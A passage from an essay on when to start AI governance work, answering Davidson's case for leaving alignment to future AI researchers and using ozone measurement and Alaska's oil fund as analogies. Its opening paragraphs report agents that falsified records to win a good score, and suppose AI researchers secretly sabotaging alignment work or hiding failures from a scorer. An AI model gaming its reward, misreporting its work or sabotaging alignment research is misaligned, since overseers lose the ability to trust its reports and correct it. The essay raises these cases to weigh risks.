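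Davidson would reply with his argument that middling alignment is unstable, because millions of AI researchers, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, would either improve it or secretly sabotage the work. Anthropic's automated researchers give some support to the idea that AI researchers would improve alignment, at least for faults that already have a benchmark.

He also considers a case in which AI systems want only their reward and don't care about helping with alignment. He thinks people would probably notice, because such systems would have no reason to hide what they had done once they had been rewarded. The attack on Hugging Face makes this less reassuring. The agents wanted a good score, and some falsified records because they thought the scorer would read them. If people judge alignment research by scoring it, a reward-seeking AI doing that research has a similar reason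 to hide its failures.

### What can wait and what can't

Davidson is right that some work will be easier later, and his argument is strongest against detailed rules for today's technology. The European Union wrote its AI Act before agents could run a purchasing department, so the Act's strictest duties miss much of the delegation that matters. A researcher who spends 2027 perfecting an approval screen for one agent may find that nobody uses that agent in 2029. The reasons to start early apply to other kinds of work:

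| Work | What happens if people postpone it |
|---|---|
| Recording who makes decisions, and how well people do the job without AI | Nobody can go back and collect the data |
| Rules on ownership, taxes and keeping people in practice | Opposition grows as firms and voters come to depend on AI |
| Deciding whether one joint project should build the most capable AI | Rival projects may be too far advanced to merge |
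| Training researchers and officials | They won't be ready when people need them |
| A formal theory of how to align whole societies | Little is lost, and AI may do much of the work |
| Detailed procedures for supervising a particular AI product | Later versions will probably be better |

Ozone research shows why measurements come first. British scientists had been measuring ozone above Halley Bay in Antarctica since the 1950s, without having to know how the readings would later be used. In 1985 they reported that springtime ozone there had fallen by about a third, which they could detect only because they had the older readings.

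The equivalent for AI would be to record how well purchasing managers judge steel before they all use agents. A researcher with unlimited AI help in 2036 could analyse the figures far better than anybody can now, but she couldn't collect them if every manager by then had learned the job with an agent. The comparison that Europe's staggered dates allow also needs a measurement before December 2027. Collecting these measurements now would make Davidson's plan to rely on AI later work better, because people could check AI's diagnosis against them.

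Timing can matter as much for rules. In 1976, Alaskans voted to amend their constitution to put part of the state's oil revenue into a permanent fund. Oil began to flow through the new pipeline the following year, so no voter or legislator yet depended on most of that money. The constitution still stops politicians from spending the fund's principal. The yearly dividend to residents came later, through an ordinary law, and the governor was able to cut it in half in 2016.
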